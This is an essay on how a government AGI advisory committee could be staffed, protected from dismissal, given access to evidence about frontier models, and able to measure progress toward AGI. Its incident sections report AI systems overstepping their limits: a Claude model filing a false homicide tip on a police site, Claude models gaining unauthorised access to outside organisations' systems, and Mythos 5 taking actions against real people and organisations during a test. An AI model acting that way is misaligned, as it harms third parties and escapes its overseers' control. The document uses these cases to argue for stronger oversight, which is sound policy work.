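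Still, an AGI committee can't simply copy the FDA, because frontier AI has only a handful of developers, all competing with one another. A member who owns shares in one developer has an interest in every application, including those of its rivals, and would have to withdraw from nearly all of them. Owning shares in several developers doesn't help much. Ties to competing drug companies may cancel out when the question is whether to approve one company's drug, but when an AGI committee advises on a capability threshold, every developer may gain from a looser threshold.

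It would be reasonable to require voting members to leave any job with a frontier developer and sell any shares in one before they start. Members who have consulted for a company could be required to recuse themselves from its cases for a few years, and those with smaller links, such as research grants or free computing time, could be required to disclose them publicly. Current employees could still contribute as witnesses or as non-voting members, the role the FDA has traditionally given drug industry representatives on its committees.

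The same rules should apply to members who represent the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings of FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these links affected votes. Their count is probably too low, because they assumed that groups whose donors they couldn't identify had no drug-company donors.

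At meetings, representatives often failed to disclose their links to sponsor-funded groups. The relevant section of the FDA's disclosure form, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form, and the agency has never posted the waivers it issues for such links. A campaign group or university institute that takes money from an AI developer would raise the same problem, so an AGI committee's form should name each developer and require members to disclose any links to it, as well as the funding of any organisation they help to run.

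### What counts as expertise

Experts on AGI are harder to identify than experts on nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a long list of machine-learning papers as a qualification to judge catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts as evidence. Most had not heard of basic concepts in AI safety, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how much risk a person saw. Informal polling at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, found many researchers who didn't know the term "artificial general intelligence", though the polling dates from 2025 or earlier and the term is surely better known now.

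Given the survey's link between knowing the concepts and being worried, a committee that requires familiarity in advance will tend to select worried people, whether learning the concepts causes the worry or worry leads people to learn them. It would be fairer to appoint some able sceptics from neighbouring fields and teach them the concepts before they first vote. They might still disagree afterwards, but they would understand the concepts.

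Hastings-Woodhouse would look for members at independent research groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, at the government's testing centre, and among people who have tested defence technology. These are good places to find people who can judge whether a safety test measured what it was supposed to. They are less likely to have people who know how a hospital or a bank would use a model, or how a court would interpret an authorisation condition.

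### Experts or citizens

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes giving ordinary people the role that others would give to experts. It responds to promises the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat for days, but a hunter who doubts the others will leave to catch a hare. A developer might likewise slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same. That trust requires a way to check what each developer is doing and a witness they all believe. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't be that witness if the laboratories engage them and define the risk thresholds. They propose a citizens'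 assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments.

Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, makes the democratic case against plans in which a few people decide for everyone else. Landemore proposes starting with a worldwide consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions, after which citizens' assemblies in each country would feed into a global one. Meta has already run small-group online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Landemore admits that the first stage might not be representative, and that AI models' values are often more extreme than the average person's.

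Part of the criticism does not apply to a committee that the state appoints and pays, because developers neither choose its members nor set the thresholds. Landemore and Tang are right that a Chinese company would still have little reason to trust an American or British committee. But an assembly would struggle with much of the committee's daily work, such as deciding within weeks whether six successful break-ins in 40 test runs are a warning or a fluke. Experts have no such advantage over an assembly in deciding how much danger is worth accepting for a cheaper medicine.

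A government could therefore ask an assembly every two or three years what level of risk is acceptable, and have the committee apply the answer once ministers have adopted it. Tech Policy Press's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a somewhat similar council of 100 representative citizens with two-year terms. After a three-month briefing on AI, the members would select three "constitutions" for AI models from a pool that includes drafts by the frontier laboratories. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing materials, so the companies would influence both the options and what the citizens learned about them.

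### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. Kennedy said the public had lost trust in the committee because of conflicts of interest. He also complained that the previous administration had filled most of the seats in 2024, which would have kept the new one from choosing a majority until 2028. Two days later he named eight replacements, including prominent critics of Covid-19 vaccines, and he went on to appoint more. The new committee weakened the recommendations for Covid-19 shots and for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns.

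The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn federal decisions that break the law or lack a reasoned basis (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy also found a breach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance rule and called Kennedy's picks "distinctly unqualified". His order barred 13 appointees from serving and set aside the committee's votes (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). It also blocked a separate CDC decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccines.

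The order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed experts. ACIP no longer had enough members to issue recommendations, and by early October it had cancelled two meetings. Trump then bypassed the committee by signing an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children, as Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported in August.

The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. By the hearing on 6 October 2026, sixteen months after the dismissals, the United States had no working vaccine committee. The government's lawyer said that Kennedy couldn't rebuild it while the court might block any new member. Chief Judge David Barron of the appeals court complained that Murphy had not explained the legal basis for barring the 13 appointees. The medical groups' lawyer replied that the order protected public health.

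### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, whose advice British ministers must seek before they change a drug's legal class. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter class against the council's advice. The next month the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, rebuked Nutt in Parliament for an article that compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and he apologised.

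In July Nutt gave a lecture, which a research centre published as a pamphlet in October. He criticised the decision on cannabis and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. On 30 October the new Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, asked Nutt to resign. Johnson said he had lost confidence in Nutt's advice, and that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt replied that he had been explaining the science. Within two weeks five members of the council resigned in protest.

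Leading scientists asked for rules to stop this happening again. In December the government published draft principles under which ministers and advisers would work towards a "shared position". Scientists objected that an adviser's job is sometimes to disagree, and the government dropped the phrase from the final version of March 2010. In the principles, the government promises advisers freedom from political interference and the right to publish their research and speak to the media, provided they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Neither side may undermine mutual trust. The government later added the principles as an annex to its non-binding code for scientific committees.

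The principles might not have prevented Nutt's dismissal. He could have cited the freedom to publish, but Johnson could have cited the duty to preserve trust.

### Which protections would have helped

| Protection | ACIP, 2025 | Nutt, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | No help: Kennedy could dismiss everyone at once | No help |
| Removal only for grounds listed in law, with evidence against each member | Kennedy would have had to make 17 separate cases | Helps if loss of confidence is not a listed ground |
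| Legal protection for advice and public statements | Little help: Kennedy's stated reason was conflicts of interest | Would probably have made the dismissal unlawful |
| Independent shortlist for new members | Could have kept out the appointees whom the judge found unqualified | No help: the dispute was about the removal |
| Balance rule | Stopped the replacements after nine months | Little help: it concerns the make-up of the whole council |

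The most valuable protection is a short list of grounds for removal, such as serious misconduct, an undeclared conflict of interest or long absence. Schuett and colleagues would also require a special majority, and would never allow a company to remove board members for the substance of their decisions. For a public committee, the law should also protect what members publish or say in public about their subject, since Nutt lost his post over a lecture rather than a formal decision.

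Listing the grounds for removal protects committee members only if someone enforces them. By law, a US president may remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said that the president had given no cause. A dismissed adviser can sue, but by the time a court rules, the members' terms may have ended and the government may have turned to other matters. Nine months passed before Judge Murphy blocked Kennedy's appointees, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time.

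The law could keep dismissed members in their seats until a court has reviewed the minister's reasons, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. Anyone accused of leaking secrets or taking bribes would lose access to confidential papers in the meantime. Under that rule, the 17 vaccine experts Kennedy dismissed could have gone on meeting while he tried to prove his case against each of them.

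## How the committee gets its information

Job security is of little use to committee members who see only what developers and officials choose to show them. The company that trained a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it, and testers, cloud providers, auditors and intelligence agencies hold parts of the rest. The EU has given its expert advisers a legal means of obtaining much of this material. In Britain and the United States, a committee would depend mainly on what developers agree to share.

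### What the committee needs to see

| Evidence | Who holds it | Route in the EU | Route in Britain and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The developer, government testing institutes, outside evaluators | The Commission can demand the developer's results or test the model itself | Voluntary testing agreements |
| Training compute | The developer; its cloud provider can estimate it | The developer must notify the Commission when training passes a set amount | Mostly voluntary disclosure |
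| Incident reports | The developer, and victims who notice | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | California requires reports of critical incidents |
| Internal use of unreleased models | The developer | Doubtful until the model reaches the market | California requires summaries of some risk assessments |
| Security against theft and sabotage | The developer, its security auditors, intelligence agencies | Developers of the most capable models must protect them, and the Commission can demand documents | Voluntary, including audits under a White House accord |

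Training compute is the easiest of these to check, because the number of chips and the length of the training run limit it. Internal use is the hardest, since a company can work with a model for months before outsiders know that it exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2, which in mid-July was available only inside the company and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, another of its most advanced models. A committee that followed only public releases would have underestimated how capable the most advanced models were, and it would know about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

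The EU's AI Act is weak on this point because it doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, goes further and requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. A committee would also want to know what work the model does inside the company, how many copies run at once and who can stop them.

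### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to establish a panel to support enforcement and to choose its members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise, as Mishcon's *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* sets out. The detailed rules followed in March 2025 and, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, call for objective criteria and an open invitation to apply. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and that their declarations of interest are public. The ban on working for providers would not, on its own, exclude someone who had left a developer the week before their term began.

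The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications for 60 seats with renewable two-year terms. It reserved 48 seats (80%) for people from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The Commission filled the seats almost a year later, on 1 June 2026. Its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), lists frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact among the members' fields. With 60 members, the panel is more a pool of specialists than a group that can debate a case together.

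According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an overview of the panel's powers, the panel advises on systemic risks, which models the strictest rules should cover, and how to test them. Its strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) reproduces the two grounds for an alert. The panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions of Article 51, which defines models with systemic risk, the class with the heaviest duties. Under the act, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with slightly fewer operations can be equally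 capable, and the panel can use an alert to bring it to the Commission's attention.

In the alert, the panel must give its reasons, describe the facts and identify a contact at the developer. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but the AI Office must first inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The office must also tell the board about any measures that follow. Article 90 sets no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to investigate.

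The panel may need confidential evidence to justify an alert, but it cannot demand that evidence directly from a company. Under Article 91, it can send the Commission a substantiated request, even if it has not issued an alert. The Commission may then order the developer to supply the information if the panel needs it for its work and the demand is proportionate. The panel can also ask the AI Office to help with its tasks, under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 1 Subject matter and scope* (2025).

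Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It has four main powers:

1. **Information.** It can require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions.
2. **Testing.** It can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint panel members to do the testing.
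3. **Corrective measures.** It can ask a developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access and giving misleading answers are both grounds for a fine.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for withholding evidence.

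It is unclear whether the panel had issued an alert by early December 2026. Article 90 requires the AI Office to inform the member states but does not require it to inform the public, so an alert could stay confidential. The panel was also only six months old, and the Commission could not enforce a demand for information during the first two months.

The Commission's discretion is the weak point in this design. Its officials may hesitate to demand an American company's test results during trade talks with Washington, and the panel cannot bypass them. A law setting up an AGI committee could require the regulator to forward each committee request within ten working days or explain its refusal in writing.

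### What fuller access changes

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under several different arrangements. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses the company's claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. That version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

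Their best guess was still that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A committee with only the public report might have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would become more dangerous as models become more capable.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. But if the company had blocked the review, the public might never have learned of it, so a committee should not accept such terms.

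METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the risks from automating AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

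More access lets a reviewer check the argument as well as the conclusion, though it does not always make the reviewer more worried. METR saw non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February 2026 edition. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

A reviewer also needs evidence from sources other than the developer. When METR (2026) assessed the sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it combined non-public material from Anthropic with its own estimate of the model's time horizon, which measures how long a task the model can complete. An AGI committee could get independent measurements like this from a government testing institute.

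### Incidents that nobody noticed

A duty to report incidents works only if the developer notices them. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

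Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the false tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that the company took more than two months to discover the submission. A reporting deadline would have made little difference, because such deadlines usually run from discovery. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery and covers only critical incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A false tip that no detective read would probably not qualify, although a committee could learn from it that the company's monitoring had missed an action on a real police website.

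Anthropic had a similar problem with more serious events. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

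The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents of similar severity. An outside request for records had exposed a gap in the company's own search, which is a good reason to let a committee ask for raw records as well as finished reports. The committee's staff could not read all 481 million transcripts, but they could check a random sample and test whether the company's software finds incidents they already know about.

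The committee cannot rely on victims to report incidents that companies don't disclose, because victims may not notice them. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed the intrusion. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Companies had supplied many of those facts through voluntary disclosures.

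A government tester can also supply some of this information. Britain's AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests. It published its own report on 4 August and Anthropic published its analysis in October, so a committee could compare the two accounts. The case also shows why a committee needs results from models tested without their safeguards, which may otherwise hide what a model is able or inclined to do.

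### Auditors whom the companies hire

The voluntary American framework for testing frontier models is based on an executive order of June 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that the order lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to PPC Land, and industry objected. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish the framework. Unless it is published, a committee outside government can't tell what evidence developers have agreed to provide.

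The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, could provide another source of information. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls and report the findings to an independent committee of the company's board, which should make sure the company fixes any problems.

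Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, a point Basu (2026) also made in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

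Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could commission a thorough audit of all its models while another paid the firm that designed its controls to check a few of its models, and both would comply with the accord. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

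An AGI committee would also have trouble getting the auditors' findings, because the accord sends them to the company's board and not to the government. A law could require auditors to send the committee a copy of each report, along with the scope of the work and a list of anything the company refused to show them. There is a precedent in British banking, where auditors must tell the regulator directly if they find certain serious problems. If the accord's auditors had a similar duty, they could become one of the committee's best sources, because their work is supposed to cover models still in training.

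### Secrets and security clearances

Developers have good reasons to guard some of this evidence. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trained its latest model, and a criminal could use a detailed account of a successful attack. But if a company may withhold anything it calls a trade secret, it can withhold almost everything of interest. The AI Act takes a better approach. Under Article 91, the developer must answer the Commission's requests, and under Article 78, those who receive the information must keep trade secrets and source code confidential.

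The committee could let members read the most sensitive files only in a secure room, with no copies. It should not share a developer's training methods with anyone who has recent links to a competitor. Members usually don't need to know these methods. They can judge a safety test from the tasks, the transcripts and the number of attempts, without knowing which data the developer used for training.

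Committee members need security clearances to read government secrets, such as intelligence about foreign laboratories or an unreleased report on a cyber weapon, and vetting can take months. Governments often refuse to clear foreigners, who make up a large share of AI researchers. If every seat required a clearance, the committee would lose many of the people who understand the models best.

The committee could instead clear a subgroup of perhaps four of its twelve members to see secret material. The other eight would then vote on advice without seeing all the evidence for it. METR's November terms suggest a partial remedy, which is to let the subgroup tell colleagues whether the secret material changes the answer, and in which direction, without revealing its contents.

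Clearances also give ministers a way around the protections against dismissal. If the vetting agency withdraws a critical member's clearance, that member would miss every important meeting, which might have the same effect as dismissal. The law should require written reasons for a withdrawal and give the member a quick appeal to an independent judge who is allowed to see the file.

### Employees who come forward

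Documents contain only what someone chose to write down. An engineer may know that a test team had two days for work that needed two weeks, or that managers reworded a worrying result before it reached the regulator. A committee will rarely learn such things unless employees can speak to it safely.

Existing whistleblower protections are partial. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act, but an employee may be alarmed by something that breaks no law. California's SB 53 is broader in that respect because it covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. But its main protection applies only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to certain recipients, such as the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors. A new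 AGI committee would have to be added to that list before anyone could safely report to it.

The law creating the committee should let any employee or contractor of a frontier developer contact its secretariat in confidence, even if their contract forbids it. The secretariat should treat a tip as a reason to ask for documents rather than as proof, since the person may misunderstand a decision or bear a grudge. If someone reports that the company cut a test short, the committee can ask for the test logs without revealing that anyone complained.

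### Developers abroad

A committee has the least information about companies outside its government's reach. The EU can use access to its market to get information from some of them. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative there. An American or Chinese company that sells in Europe therefore has to answer the Commission's requests, unlike one that trains a model for its own government and never offers it in Europe.

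Agreements between allies can help a committee get information about foreign laboratories, as AISI's tests of American models show. A committee has to rely on public releases, intelligence reports and estimates of computing power for information about a rival state's laboratories.

Public releases are the best of the three sources when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computers can run the model, and a government institute can test it for as long as it likes without asking permission. Several Chinese developers publish weights, so a Western committee may be able to examine their released models more thoroughly than those of a secretive company at home. But the committee can't see what those developers have held back, and a released model may be months older than the developer's best unreleased one.

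Chip counts help to show what a developer could be training out of sight. Analysts can estimate the number of chips at a site from sales records, satellite pictures and the site's electricity supply. Suppose that they find 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a training run lasts 90 days and uses 40% of that capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would take

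100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations,

or about thirty times the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

The uncertainty is large. If the site has between 50,000 and 200,000 chips and uses 20% to 50% of their capacity, the result ranges from about 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶. The chips may also be serving customers instead of training anything, or the developer may have found a method that needs a tenth of the computing power. Even so, the lowest figure is well above the EU's line, so the committee could conclude with some confidence that the site is big enough to matter.

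Intelligence agencies may know what the chips are being used for, but the committee can't question their sources, and an agency may exaggerate or overlook a rival's progress. The cleared members should at least ask how confident the agency is, what evidence would change its mind, and whether its estimate fits the chip count. A claim that a foreign laboratory is close to AGI could lead a government to relax the conditions on its own developers, so the committee should record how much of the claim it could check.

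## How the committee measures progress towards AGI

A claim that a laboratory is "close to AGI" means little until the committee has defined AGI, and the American texts do not share a definition. Section 1535 of the defence act does not define it at all, so the Pentagon's committee has no fixed standard for measuring progress. The amendment that Representative Harrigan put to the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including hacking, persuasion, scientific research, self-improvement, and chemical, biological and nuclear applications. Sanders and Casar's summary sets a lower bar under a more alarming name, counting a system that only matches people as superintelligence.

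Suppose a model does most office work as well as a typical graduate but can't match a specialist in virology or network security. It would count as AGI if the standard is human performance across most kinds of cognitive work, but it would not meet Harrigan's definition. The Sanders–Casar plan might make it illegal to build.

The tiers of AGI in Harrigan's amendment would reduce this problem. A committee could use them more easily than a single threshold, because it could recommend a different response at each tier. But the tiers would emphasise weapons, hacking, deception and military research, so a system that could replace most accountants might barely count.

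Panellists at a 2025 Federation of American Scientists meeting offered more definitions, including a system able to "automate the process of automation". They mostly agreed that exam-style tests were a poor guide to strategic risk. The federation later suggested watching for practical abilities, such as automating research, working alone for long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military decisions. A committee could report on these abilities without voting on whether AGI had arrived, but it would need a way to measure each one.

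### A percentage score

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) is the most ambitious attempt to quantify how close AI is to AGI. Its more than thirty authors include Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human test results and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper adapts human tests to ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total out of 100.

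GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 58%, according to *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. The models did well in mathematics, reading and writing but scored near 0% on storing long-term memories, so they had to relearn the context in every conversation.

Two scores are too few to predict when a model will reach 100%. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, and a straight line through their scores would reach 100% in late 2028, but progress may not be linear and the last points may be the hardest. The total score can also conceal a missing ability, because a model could score 90% while retaining nothing from one day to the next. A committee should therefore publish all ten scores and pay particular attention to memory. It would have to commission the tests itself, since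 the paper has no scores for models newer than GPT-5.

Some critics think the whole approach misses a quality that most people have and models lack. *A bad definition of AGI* describes a chatbot that made a requested change and then, when asked whether the change was a good idea, answered that it absolutely was not. A competent hairdresser would have raised the objection before cutting. On this view, nobody has yet defined the missing quality well enough to test for it.

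Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* argues that every available test of AI ability is flawed, much as IQ tests are for people. It also shows how much a result can depend on spending. OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on one well-known reasoning test in its efficient mode, and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much was spent to achieve it.

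### Time horizons

METR introduced a different kind of measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. It doesn't measure how long the AI can work, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

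1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. The AI attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and rescore them.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
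4. The 50% time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

The curve has a simple form. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the chance reaches 80% only for tasks of 3 hours or less. A committee that reads "12 hours" as "can do a day and a half's work" has misunderstood the number.

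The horizon has grown quickly. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's suite of 228 tasks had 31 of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of those (METR, 2026). In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

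Most tests eventually stop being useful because models' scores get close to the maximum. This is called saturation, and it can make rapid progress look like a plateau. Understanding AI describes how it happened to MMLU, a popular set of exam questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the realistic maximum is around 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their scores.

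METR responded in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

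Outside checks suggest that the rate of growth is more reliable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

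However, equal growth in time horizons can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A committee that saw the same doubling time in both periods would underrate the progress made in the later one.

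### Combined scores and computing power

Epoch AI, a research group, tries to avoid saturation by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model assigns each AI system an ability and each test a difficulty. The further a system's ability exceeds a test's difficulty, the better it does on that test. Because the tests overlap, an old system and a new one can appear on the same scale even if nobody gave them the same test. The units are arbitrary, so the committee should look at how fast the scores rise.

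Anthropic keeps its own version of this index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

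Computing power is easier to count, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. But a count of training operations has become a less reliable guide to what models can do, because it misses gains made after the initial training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from this later work, including letting models use more computing power while they answer.

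The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are slower but broader, and include social interaction and the handling of physical objects, which software tests don't cover. They rate AI on nine scales, each with five levels, the top level being roughly human performance. The first edition, in 2025, put the systems of late 2024 mostly at levels 2 and 3. Five levels are too coarse to show a change between two model releases, but they would help a committee explain to a minister where AI is still weak.

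### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A model can be dangerous long before it is general, so the committee also needs tests of particular harms. The simplest tests are sets of questions that an expert could answer. In others, the model attempts a task, such as breaking into a replica network. For biology, the most informative tests compare a group of novices who have the model's help with a group who don't.

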